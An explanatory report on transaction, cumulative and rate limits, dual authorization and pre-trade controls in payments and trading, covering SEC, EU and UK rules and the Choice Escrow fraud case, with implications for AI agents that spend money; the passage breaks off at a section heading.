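# Money limits and dual authorization in payments and trading, and what they imply for AI agents that spend

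## What money limits and second approvals do

Money limits cap how much a person, company or computer program can pay or trade. Banks apply them to cards and online accounts, employers to staff who pay invoices, and brokers and exchanges to orders from trading firms. Many organisations also require a second person to approve payments above a set amount. These controls limit losses from theft and from mistakes, including those of software that can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices. They are therefore obvious candidates for controlling AI agents, meaning AI systems that make payments, purchases or trades on someone's behalf. An agent's limits may be set in a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

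### Limits on size, total and speed

A transaction limit is the largest amount that a system will accept in a single payment or order. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that British contactless cards have a limit of £100 per tap and that the average tap is just under £18, so most shoppers rarely reach the limit.

A transaction limit doesn't stop a thief with a stolen card from tapping again in the next shop. The cards therefore also have a cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period, an account or a task. The cardholder has to enter a PIN after at most £300 of spending or after a certain number of consecutive taps, which the consumer group Which? puts at five. For large purchases the spending limit applies first, since five taps of £100 would come to £500, but five average taps come to about £90, so for those the tap limit applies first.

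Since 19 March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has let banks with strong fraud controls set their own contactless limits, though it expects most to keep the old ones for now. Phone payments never had the fixed £100 limit, because the phone checks the owner's face or thumbprint every time. Tapping a card involves no identity check, and the card limits are there to make up for that.

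The effect of a cumulative limit depends on how the bank defines the period and which payments it counts. One US institution's *Online Transaction Limits* page lists bill-payment limits of $10,000 per payment, $25,000 per business day and $50,000 per rolling 30 days. A customer could pay out $25,000 late on one business day and another $25,000 early on the next, reaching the monthly limit within hours. Any daily limit that resets at a fixed time allows up to twice that amount to be spent just before and after the reset. The business-banking system described in e-bankplus' *Limits and Approvals* includes the new payment in the running total before comparing it with the daily limit. If the total left that payment out, the last payment of the day could exceed the limit.

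A rate limit caps the number of payments or orders per unit of time. For example, a bank might accept no more than three transfers an hour from one account. Exchanges apply rate limits to trading computers and call them message throttles. In 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes, or 500 a second, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). The exchange rejected about 400,000 of them, but its message traffic still slowed severely. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends in *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) that a throttle never reject a cancellation. A trader trying to withdraw many mistaken orders has to send many cancellations.

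### Blocks, warnings and second approvals

When a transaction breaches a limit, the system can apply a hard block, which the sender cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning the sender can dismiss. A banking app uses a soft block when it asks whether the customer knows the payee. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading firm makes the same distinction, defining hard blocks as limits that individual traders cannot override. A soft block works only if the person who made the mistake can recognise it. In the incident behind the notice, a trader did not realise they had made an input error and overrode every soft warning on the screen.

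Whoever sets a limit can change it, so a limit is a hard block only for a person or program that cannot. For a similar reason, FIA recommends that traders should not be able to override a kill switch (a control that disables all trading at once) after their broker has activated it. It also recommends that the system reject orders for any instrument that has no size limit set. If someone forgets to set a limit, trading in that instrument then stops, which someone will soon notice, instead of continuing without a limit.

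Dual authorization, which banks also call four-eyes or maker-checker, requires one person to enter a transaction and another to approve it. It usually applies only above an approval threshold. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control*, a guide for business customers, gives the example of two partners who let their accountant pay up to £1,000 alone. The accountant can prepare a larger payment, but it isn't sent until a partner approves it.

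According to the guide, the bank compares each payment in a batch with the £1,000 threshold and ignores the batch's total, so the accountant can send five payments of £1,000 at once, £5,000 in all, without any approval. The threshold doesn't prevent a second batch either. Because payments can add up this way, an approval threshold needs a cumulative limit too, just as the £100 contactless limit does.

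Dual authorization can also lapse when a business has too few approvers. South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval* rules in the United States require a second approver for payments at or above the threshold, but if nobody else at the business has permission to approve, the payment goes through with one person's approval. A second person's presence is also not enough, because software can require two people but can't make the second one check the payment. NIST's *dual authorization* entry, from the US standards institute's security glossary, requires two authorized people who are each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures.

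### Counting what is committed, and checking first

Exposure is the money that could be lost on the transactions a person or program has completed, plus those it has committed to but not yet completed. A limit that leaves out pending transactions can be exceeded. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 budget has placed four orders of $2,000 each, and no seller has yet collected the money. If the limit counts only completed payments, the agent's spending is still zero, so it can place a fifth order. If all five complete, the bill is $10,000.

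When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule on brokers who give customers access to markets, it held that brokers should measure "orders entered rather than executions obtained", because exposure builds up very quickly in electronic markets. In its Federal Register notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to count only executed trades and block further orders once those trades had passed the limit. It conceded that some strategies enter many orders and complete few, so counting every order in full can greatly overstate the risk. A broker may therefore discount open orders according to their likelihood of execution, provided it keeps checking the accuracy of the model behind the discount. A shopping agent probably has less to discount, since most purchase orders go through.

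Total exposure is harder to track when a customer trades in several markets. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five markets. The broker may set a $200,000 limit at each, but may not raise the limit at one market to use what the customer has left at the others. This keeps the customer within the total even if the five checks share no information. However, the broker must then refuse a $300,000 order at one market even if the customer has nothing open at the others.

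A pre-trade control automatically checks an order before it reaches the market, whereas monitoring after the event can come too late. The Chicago Fed's 2010 letter retells the story of a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, when an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise what had happened, but no human supervisor could have acted usefully within 16 seconds. The story is more an illustration than a documented case, because it comes from the head of the exchange Eurex, who told it on a conference panel four years after the event, apparently without naming the firm.

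Besides being delayed, monitoring can miss a position that builds up slowly, which a cumulative limit catches. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 market professionals and technology vendors. Every exchange and two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms in the study had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One exchange said it could detect such an algorithm if prices moved sharply, but not if the algorithm built up a position slowly.

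Checks made afterwards draw on more information. A customer may trade through several brokers, and only the combined records show the whole position. FIA therefore places credit controls, which guard against a customer being unable to pay, after the trade. Checks made beforehand also take time, and firms that compete on speed are tempted to drop them. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up trading before a rogue trader cost it $141.5 million in February 2008.

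### Wrong payments and wrong trades

Suppose someone sends $1 million to the wrong account and cannot get it back. The loss is $1 million. Now suppose someone buys $1 million of shares by mistake. The buyer still owns the shares and can sell them, so the loss is whatever the price has moved in the meantime plus the cost of selling:

payment loss = amount sent − amount recovered

trading loss = value traded × adverse price move (in per cent) + cost of unwinding

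According to the FCA, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in error and lost $48 million, about 3.4 per cent of the amount sold. An irrecoverable payment of the same size would have cost about 29 times as much. The loss on a mistaken purchase of goods falls between the two, depending on whether the seller takes returns.

A trading limit may cap notional value or gross position. Notional value is the full market value of an order or position, usually far more than the loss it would cause. Gross position is the sum of everything bought and everything sold short (sold without owning it, in the hope of buying it back at a lower price), without offsetting one against the other. A firm that has bought $3 million of shares and sold short $2 million has a gross position of $5 million, even though gains on one side may partly offset losses on the other when the market moves. Unlike a cap on irrecoverable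 payments, which directly caps the loss, a cap on notional value or gross position limits losses only indirectly. The percentage lost can be much higher than Citigroup's, and for a short sale it has no ceiling because a price can rise without limit.

### How much a faulty system can lose

These pieces combine into a bound on the damage that a faulty payment system can do before someone stops it. Let T be the transaction limit, r the number of transactions per minute, t the minutes until someone detects the fault and stops the system, and C the cumulative limit. The system can make at most r × t payments of at most T each, and it can never exceed C:

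maximum loss = the smaller of C and (T × r × t)

Suppose an agent can pay up to $500 at a time and makes ten payments a minute. A fault sends every payment to the wrong place, and nobody intervenes for 45 minutes, which is about how long the software malfunction that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012 lasted. Without a cumulative limit, the loss can reach $500 × 10 × 45 = $225,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount.

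The agent reaches the daily limit after ten payments, which take one minute. After that, the loss is the same whether someone notices in five minutes or five hours, unless a new day begins and the limit resets. Without the cumulative limit, every extra minute costs up to $5,000. The other limits could in principle keep the loss to $5,000 over 45 minutes, but only by restricting the agent to one $500 payment every four and a half minutes, or to ten payments a minute of about $11 each. Either restriction would severely hamper an agent with ordinary work to do. A cumulative limit interferes only when the day's total is unusually high, though it then blocks legitimate spending as well.

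FIA similarly treats kill switches as a last resort that may be redundant where adequate pre-trade controls exist at every level. A kill switch shortens the time t, which no longer affects the calculation once the limit C is reached.

Real systems can break the conditions this bound depends on. The cumulative total has to include commitments, or payments in progress will push spending over the limit. A fault that runs past midnight, when the daily limit resets, can lose another $5,000. Ten agents with a $5,000 limit each can lose $50,000 between them unless a common limit covers them all. For trades, the formula caps the value traded, but the loss also depends on how far the price moves. Where a second person must approve payments above some amount, that amount replaces T for everything the agent does alone, so choosing the threshold requires its own calculation.

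### What kinds of evidence exist

FIA asserts that risk controls in automated trading, "when they were used, have proven effective", but it offers no figures and represents the industry that runs the controls. Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Legal texts show what firms must do, but not whether they do it. Incident reports reconstruct how particular limits failed, but investigators seldom write one about a limit that worked, so the reports are a poor guide to how often limits fail. Experiments and field data show how people behave when they approve someone else's payment, or when they operate just below a threshold. Tests of AI agents show how the software behaves, but only under the conditions the testers chose. Economic models, like the bound above, derive results from assumptions, and a reader who rejects the assumptions can ignore the results.

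## Legal texts: what must be checked before an order reaches the market

An order for shares on a US exchange has to go through a registered broker. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and is known as the Market Access Rule, requires that broker to check the order automatically before sending it on. The rule covers customers' orders and the broker's own trading, whether a person or a program produced the order, so these checks already apply when an AI agent buys shares through a US broker.

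However, the financial checks mainly protect the broker. They must limit "the financial exposure of the broker or dealer", because the broker is responsible for every trade made under its identifier. An agent could lose the whole $50,000 in a customer's account without coming near a threshold that the broker set to protect itself. The SEC lets customers add stricter controls, and the agent's owner would need them to protect the $50,000.

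### What the US rule requires of a broker

The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer in advance, and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its system must reject any order that would take the cumulative total past the threshold, though authorised staff can change the threshold during the day. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower thresholds for a particular sector or security. The SEC expects the broker to review each customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing a threshold, document the decision, and revise the threshold when circumstances change.

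A customer can stay within a credit threshold and still send a mistaken order, so the rule has a separate requirement for errors. The broker must reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is inappropriate, whether judged one by one or over a short period. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would not stop the mistake, but a check against the market price would, because the bid is a thousand times the share's price.

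Duplicates are harder to define. A program stuck in a loop sends the same order repeatedly, but so does a trader splitting a large purchase into equal pieces. One commenter on the draft rule warned that brokers would reject orders that were not really duplicates, and another asked the SEC to drop the requirement or clarify it. The SEC kept it and told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns and order history. An AI purchasing agent that orders the same printer paper twice in a week would pose the same problem.

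The remaining checks concern regulation. For example, before sending an order, the broker's system must confirm that no trading halt is in force and that the customer may trade the security. The broker must allow only people and accounts it has authorised to use its trading systems, and must ensure that its surveillance staff immediately receive a report of every trade.

All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable checks, and the SEC objected that such customers were in effect policing themselves. A broker may buy its software from another company and leave it running on that company's premises, provided that the company is independent of the customer and only the broker may decide to change the settings. One commenter argued that customers' own technology could be just as effective.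 Another feared that the delay from independent checks "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements. The SEC kept the requirement, reasoning that the broker is responsible for the trades.

The one exception is that a broker may, by written contract, hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker may not hand over the credit and capital thresholds. For an AI agent that makes payments, the equivalent would be to have the bank or payment company control the limits, so that neither the agent nor its supplier could change them.

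At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted a risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead, but the SEC wanted the most senior management to be responsible. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

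### The rule came before Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 predates Knight Capital's loss in August 2012, although people sometimes assume it was a response to that loss. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, and most of it applied from 14 July 2011. In the Federal Register (2011), the SEC announced an extension to 30 November 2011 for the credit and capital thresholds and for all the requirements for fixed-income securities such as bonds. The whole rule had therefore applied for eight months when Knight's software failed.

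Three trade associations had asked for the extension. They told the SEC that many brokers did not yet have the threshold controls the rule required, and that the fixed-income market had generally not used such pre-trade controls. Only months earlier, the SEC had estimated that most brokers already had pre-trade controls of some kind and were close to full compliance. The associations had an interest in delay, but the SEC found their reasons sufficient and granted the extension.

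In 2010, the SEC was most worried about "naked" access, in which brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without pre-trade controls. The SEC cited a press report that such orders made up 38 per cent of US share trading, though Lime, a brokerage firm, gave a range of 10 to 38 per cent.

Errors had also occurred before the SEC's proposal. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single market participant drove Google's share price down by as much as 93 per cent. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets fell more than 5 per cent in minutes and soon recovered, came after the proposal, and the SEC cited it in the final version as an example of how quickly prices can move.

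The SEC also calculated the value of the orders a faulty algorithm could send, using much the same method as the earlier bound for payments. In its example, the algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so stopping the algorithm would take a cumulative threshold or perhaps a check for repeated orders.

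The additions since 2012 mostly concern supervision and staff. In April 2014 the SEC's staff published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*, which are not binding. One answer narrows the exception that lets a broker hand checks to another broker. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, the second broker must be better placed to run the check and must not be trading for its own account. FINRA later issued guidance on supervising algorithmic trading, and it now requires brokers' staff who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

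### The European standard

The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, which the industry calls RTS 6, goes into more detail about the checks. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to apply four controls to orders in every financial instrument:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders priced outside a set range
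- a maximum order value, in money
- a maximum order volume, in shares or other units
- a maximum number of messages, counting new orders, changes and cancellations

The value and volume limits catch different mistakes. An order for a million shares at one cent each is worth €10,000, so a value limit may let it pass, but a volume limit can stop it. An order for 100 shares at €5,000 each is small by volume but costs €500,000. The price collar has to work both on single orders and over a period. An algorithm that raises a price by 1 per cent at a time could pass a check that compares each order only with the latest price.

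Article 15 also requires a trading system to shut off after a strategy has been repeated automatically a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The US rule requires brokers to look for duplicate orders but doesn't require a person to restart the program. Article 12, headed "Kill functionality", also requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, but this doesn't affect trades that have already gone through.

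Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a form of dual authorization in which the second check comes from outside the trading desk.

Exchanges have to run their own checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the UK rules for trading venues, requires price collars and value and volume limits for each instrument. Some US commenters wanted exchanges to take over such checks from brokers, because every order would then face the same test. The SEC welcomed exchange controls as an addition but left the responsibility with brokers. A broker can add up a customer's activity across several exchanges, which a single exchange can't do because it receives only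 the orders sent to it.

The EU provisions have applied since 3 January 2018, and *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, on the legal database Better Regulation, lists no known changes to the current version. In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, still based its guidance on RTS 6 in the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The UK kept Article 15 when it left the EU, and its regulator, the FCA, was still assessing firms against RTS 6 in August 2025 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

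### Who should choose the amounts

Neither the US rule nor Article 15 sets any amount in dollars, euros or shares. The US rule calls for "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls. Article 15 refers to "uncommonly large" orders and requires firms to base their market and credit limits on factors such as their capital, trading strategy and risk tolerance.

Firms differ too much for one set of amounts to suit them all. A broker that serves small investors and one that serves high-frequency traders need different controls, and the SEC used this comparison when it rejected a "one-size-fits-all" standard. Fixed amounts would also go out of date. A limit of 10,000 shares allows a $20,000 order when the share price is $2, and a $200,000 order once the price rises to $20. Under Article 15, firms must adjust their market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change. If the law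 fixed the amounts, regulators would have to amend it each time.

Commenters complained that the duty to set narrower thresholds "where appropriate" was vague, and one feared that the SEC could find a broker in breach for not narrowing its thresholds enough. A published amount would have removed that doubt. The SEC kept the wording, saying it was intended to give brokers flexibility.

The same flexibility lets a firm choose a limit that never stops anything. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second. A $10 million threshold would stop it in under two seconds, while a $1 billion threshold would let it run for nearly three minutes, longer than the two minutes the SEC allowed for someone to detect the problem. Both are preset thresholds that reject orders. Whether the higher one is "appropriate" depends on the customer, and an examiner may not ask until after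 a loss. In 2016 the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch for setting limits too high to be effective.

Brokers also have a commercial reason to set limits high. A broker that rejects a good customer's order may lose the customer. If it lets a faulty order through, other investors bear part of the loss because they trade at a distorted price. The broker also bears some of the loss, especially if the customer can't pay. The limits that brokers choose will therefore probably protect the brokers' own capital better than they protect the market.

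In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, a detailed rule that would have required firms that trade futures by algorithm to limit the size, price and frequency of their orders. The proposal met strong opposition, particularly to a provision on officials' access to trading firms' source code, and the CFTC withdrew it in 2020. The *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* that it adopted instead require exchanges to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, but let the exchanges decide which controls are suitable. Even Regulation AT would have let firms set the amounts, so the change was in who should run the controls and how closely the law should describe them.

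A regulator can let firms set their own limits and still make a useless limit hard to defend. The SEC partly does this by expecting brokers to document their reasons. If a customer has never sent more than $5 million of orders in a day, the broker would have to explain in writing why it chose a threshold of $1 billion. An agent's owner could apply the same test by comparing the agent's limit with the most it has needed to spend in a day.

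### What supervisors have found

Most firms that European supervisors have recently examined have pre-trade controls. The FCA looked at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and judged the pre-trade controls adequate at all of them. Most had adjusted the controls to the type of algorithm and asset, and many ran them on an internal server so that an order that breached them could not leave the firm. But some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, and some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for them, so an outdated limit could easily stay in place.

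The result is encouraging, but the FCA reviewed only ten firms and relied largely on their self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, which it followed up with data requests and meetings. It published none of the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how much a faulty algorithm could lose before a control stopped it. Firms that trade with their own money also have a stronger reason to set tight limits than brokers whose customers would bear most of the loss.

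The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they moved it to a new market. The owner of an AI agent could likewise start it on a low spending limit and go back to a low limit whenever it takes on a new kind of purchase.

In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators across the EU examined firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices often varied and were not always robust. ESMA responded to these findings with a non-binding briefing in 2026.

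In the United States, examiners have found more basic failures. According to Global Relay's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report*, some firms had not set pre-trade order limits or capital thresholds, more than 13 years after the thresholds became compulsory, and some relied too heavily on outside vendors. FINRA's findings come from its oversight of individual firms and don't show how common such failures are.

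FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) again has a section on the Market Access Rule, and a new one on generative AI. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA considers ongoing human monitoring of a model's outputs essential and notes that autonomous agents may require new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Restricting access determines which accounts and markets an agent can reach, but a broker would still need a money limit for those.

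ESMA advises firms to consider retesting their algorithms after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component or change a threshold. It warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and when it outsources trading, it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, another law firm's summary, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

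A firm cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve each order. ESMA treats an order as algorithmic trading if a program chose its price, quantity or timing, even when a trader must authorise it before it goes out. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm executes the trade. An investment firm whose AI agent drafts orders for a trader to approve would therefore have to run the automatic checks on each order.

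## Legal texts: payment limits and when a second approval is required

US brokers must check every order they send to an exchange, but payment limits have several sources. The payment system caps each payment, the bank caps what a customer can send, and customers can often set lower caps or require a second approval. US law lets banks and their customers set most of the limits on business payments, but it determines who bears the loss when a thief gets past the controls.

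### What the payment systems allow

The United States has two instant payment systems, which move money between banks at any hour and let the recipient use it immediately. The Federal Reserve runs FedNow, and The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, runs RTP. Payroll and bill payments mostly travel in batches over the older ACH network, which has a faster Same Day service. Britain's instant system is Faster Payments.

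| System | Largest single payment | In force since | Previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow | $10 million | November 2025 | $1 million |
| RTP | $10 million | February 2025 | $1 million |
| Same Day ACH | $1 million | March 2022 | $100,000 |
| Faster Payments | £1 million | February 2022 | £250,000 |

These limits have risen sharply. RTP began at $25,000, according to The Clearing House's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), and its limit is now 400 times as high. Faster Payments started at £10,000 in 2008. Vixio's *You Can Now Send £1m On Faster Payments* links the later increases to banks' better understanding of the risks. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, will raise the Same Day ACH limit to $10 million on 17 September 2027, according to its *Same Day ACH Per Payment Limit to Increase to $10 Million* (2026).

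The main reason the operators give for raising their limits is demand from businesses. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) mentions payroll funding, supplier payments and commercial property deals. RTP carried $481 billion in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, according to The Clearing House's *RTP® Network Hits $481 Billion in Q2 as Higher-Value Instant Payments Surge* (2025). The Clearing House has an interest in promoting its own system, but the jump suggests that the old limit had kept many large payments out.

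A limit this high gives an ordinary customer little protection. RTP handles about 1.18 million payments a day, so the average payment that quarter was roughly $4,500, and the limit is more than 2,000 times that. Banks can set lower limits, and FedNow also lets them set thresholds for payment value and frequency by customer type, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*.

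British banks' own limits vary widely. Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, lists them in *Transaction limits*. A personal customer can send £5,000 online at Zempler Bank, £25,000 at HSBC and £50,000 at Barclays, while HSBC's business customers can send £1 million. Banks also differ on whether the limit is higher in a branch or online. Halifax allows £250,000 in a branch but only £25,000 online, whereas HSBC's personal customers can send less in a branch (£10,000) than online. Nationwide may apply a lower limit when a customer pays someone for the first time, which makes sense because a thief usually has to add a new payee.

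### What a bank lets each customer send

The ACH rules require a bank to set an exposure limit for every business that sends payments through it. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) defines this as a limit on the dollar value of credits and debits the business may send over a given period, so the limit is cumulative. A credit sends money out, as in payroll, and a debit pulls money in, as when a utility collects a bill. Debits create exposure too, because the payer's bank can return a debit after the business has spent the money, and the business's own bank then has to recover it.

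Nacha does not set the limit amounts. EPCOR's *Establishing, Implementing, Reviewing ACH Exposure Limits*, a guide for banks based on the 2019 rules, recommends that lending staff examine a business's finances much as they would for an unsecured loan. The bank should also estimate the value and frequency of the files the business will send, and consider whether they make sense for its trade. Lending and payments staff should review the limit together at least once a year. EPCOR advises setting limits by settlement date, since a business may send files on different days that all settle on the same day.

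Bennett (2025) argues in *Why are Exposure Limits So Important?* that banks need these limits even when customers must have the money in their accounts before sending it, an arrangement called prefunding. Many banks ask why. Prefunding protects the bank against a customer who can't pay, but it doesn't protect the customer against a thief, who can take over a well-funded account and empty it without breaching a prefunding rule. Similarly, giving an AI agent a prepaid balance of $50,000 caps the owner's loss at that amount but doesn't stop the agent from losing all of it.

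Bennett's other example is a payroll company that sends the same payroll twice. Suppose an employer pays $200,000 every two weeks and the bank sets a limit of $250,000 per day. If the duplicate settles a day after the original, both payments are within the limit. A limit of $250,000 over any five days would stop the duplicate. The Nacha rules therefore require banks to monitor activity across several settlement dates.

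The bank can hold a payment that exceeds the limit and ask the customer to confirm it. Legitimate payments, such as year-end bonuses, may also exceed the limit. Bennett reports that most customers approve such payments quickly and appreciate the check, but he gives no figures, and quick approval could mean that the customer barely looked.

Banks also face payment limits. They pay one another through accounts at the Federal Reserve, and during the day a bank may pay out more than its account holds because money owed to it will arrive later. The Fed calls the most a bank can overdraw without posting collateral its "net debit cap". The six categories of cap range from zero to "high", and a bank generally has to be financially healthy to have a cap above zero. With the Fed's approval, some banks can pledge collateral to go beyond their caps.

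Most of these caps don't block payments. According to the Federal Reserve (2022), the regional Reserve Banks generally check afterward whether a bank has exceeded its cap. They monitor some accounts in real time, and for those they can stop a payment that the bank has neither the funds nor the overdraft capacity to cover. Checking afterward may be adequate for a healthy, closely supervised bank, but it would be a poor model for an agent that could empty an account in minutes.

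The Fed proposed a stricter arrangement for payment companies in May 2026. Its new accounts would not allow overdrafts, so companies would have to prefund their payments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Proposes Limited-Purpose Reserve Bank Accounts for Payments Firms*. An earlier version capped each balance at the lower of $500 million or 10 per cent of the company's assets. The Reserve Banks would now set each cap, up to a maximum of $1 billion, based on the company's expected payments and review it at least annually, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account*.

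### Limits that customers choose

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/886, requires banks to let customers, on request, set a limit on their instant payments in euros, either per payment or per day. If a payment would exceed the limit, the bank must refuse it and tell the customer how to change the limit. Euro-area banks have had to offer outgoing instant payments under these rules since 9 October 2025.

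The customer may change the cap at any time before placing an order. A thief or an agent that can log in as the customer may also be able to change it, unless the bank requires a separate check.

### How a second approval works

In business banking, dual authorization puts a waiting stage between entering a payment and sending it. Judge Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, describes how it worked at one US bank. With an approval threshold added, the steps are as follows:

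1. An employee logs in with a personal user name and password and enters the payee and the amount.
2. The system compares the amount with the threshold. If the payment doesn't need a second approval, it goes to the bank.
3. Otherwise the payment joins a queue of pending orders, and the bank doesn't act on it yet.
4. A second authorised employee logs in with a different user name and password and approves or rejects it.
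5. Approval releases the order to the bank, which sends the money.

A second login is of little use if a thief can capture both passwords on one infected computer. In 2011 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank regulators, therefore listed approval "through different access devices" among its examples of effective controls. In the same document, *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, the FFIEC also warned of malware that changes a payment's details after the customer has entered them. Such malware may also control what an approver sees on the infected computer, so using a separate, clean device gives the approver a chance to notice the altered payee.

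Another weak point is the administrator, who can add users and change limits. Someone who takes over the administrator's account could create a second approver and approve their own payment. Under the 2011 supplement, a bank's security programme should at minimum include stronger controls on administrators and a process for detecting unusual activity. FFIEC based both measures on incidents it had reviewed but published no figures on how much fraud they prevented.

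The 2011 supplement also suggested limits on single payments and on the account's total exposure, based on expected activity, and separate limits for the business and each of its users. Its examples included requiring business customers to use dual control (the American term for dual authorization) for higher-risk functions. In 2021 FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* replaced both the supplement and the 2005 guidance that the supplement had updated. The new text is milder. It gives examples of good practice, imposes no new requirements, and describes dual control as something banks make available to business customers.

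Neither the 2011 nor the 2021 guidance sets an amount above which a second person must approve a payment. The bank decides which controls to offer, and the customer usually chooses the threshold. A larger organisation may have several thresholds, set out in an approval matrix that matches amounts to approvers. For example, a city treasury might let a clerk send up to $10,000 alone, require a supervisor's approval for payments up to $250,000, and require the finance director's approval above that. Like a single threshold, the matrix also needs a cumulative limit.

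The 2021 guidance covers outside companies that customers allow into their accounts, such as budgeting services. Some log in with the customer's own password, while others use separate credentials issued by the bank. Separate credentials are important for an AI agent that prepares payments, because if the owner gives it both employees' passwords to save time, it can enter a payment and approve it, and the bank will record two approvals.

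### The customer who declined dual control

Choice Escrow was a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed. In 2009 it opened an account at BancorpSouth, which required a password and software that recognised each employee's computer. The bank also offered a daily limit on wire transfers and dual control. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risks of letting one person approve payments alone.

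In November 2009 Choice learned of a scam in which thieves used a virus to steal passwords and send money abroad. Its director of business development, Jim Payne, asked BancorpSouth whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank said it couldn't block only foreign transfers and recommended dual control as the best solution. Payne declined again because one employee was often alone in the office, which would make dual control "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

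An employee later fell for such a scam. The virus captured the employee's password and let the thief imitate the employee's computer, which defeated both remaining checks. On 17 March 2010 the thief ordered a transfer of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth sent the money, attempts to recover it failed, and Choice sued.

The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled in June 2014 that Choice had to bear the loss. It rejected Payne's reason for declining dual control. The employee he named wasn't authorised to send payments, and the two who were authorised worked full time and were normally in the office. One could enter a payment in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. Choice also generally knew the closing dates in advance, and it could have authorised more staff.

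The court considered dual control a strong protection because two employees at one company were unlikely to fall for the same email scam. It estimated that one in every few thousand recipients clicks on such an email. If the figure is one in 3,000 and the two employees act independently, the chance that both click is one in nine million. But colleagues often receive the same email and may share a network, so the real chance is probably much higher. Thieves can also persuade both approvers that a payment is genuine, as happened in some later cases. An AI agent that checks another agent's payments has a similar weakness if both run on the same model.

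A daily limit might not have prevented the theft from Choice. The opinion gives the example of a $10,000 limit, which would have stopped the theft but also most of Choice's ordinary business, since its transfers ran from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand. Choice had ordered at least one transfer larger than the stolen $440,000, so a limit high enough for its largest genuine transfer would have let the theft through, provided that Choice had sent little else that day. In such a business, a second approval may catch a wrong payment of an ordinary size, which a limit can't do.

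### The "commercially reasonable" test

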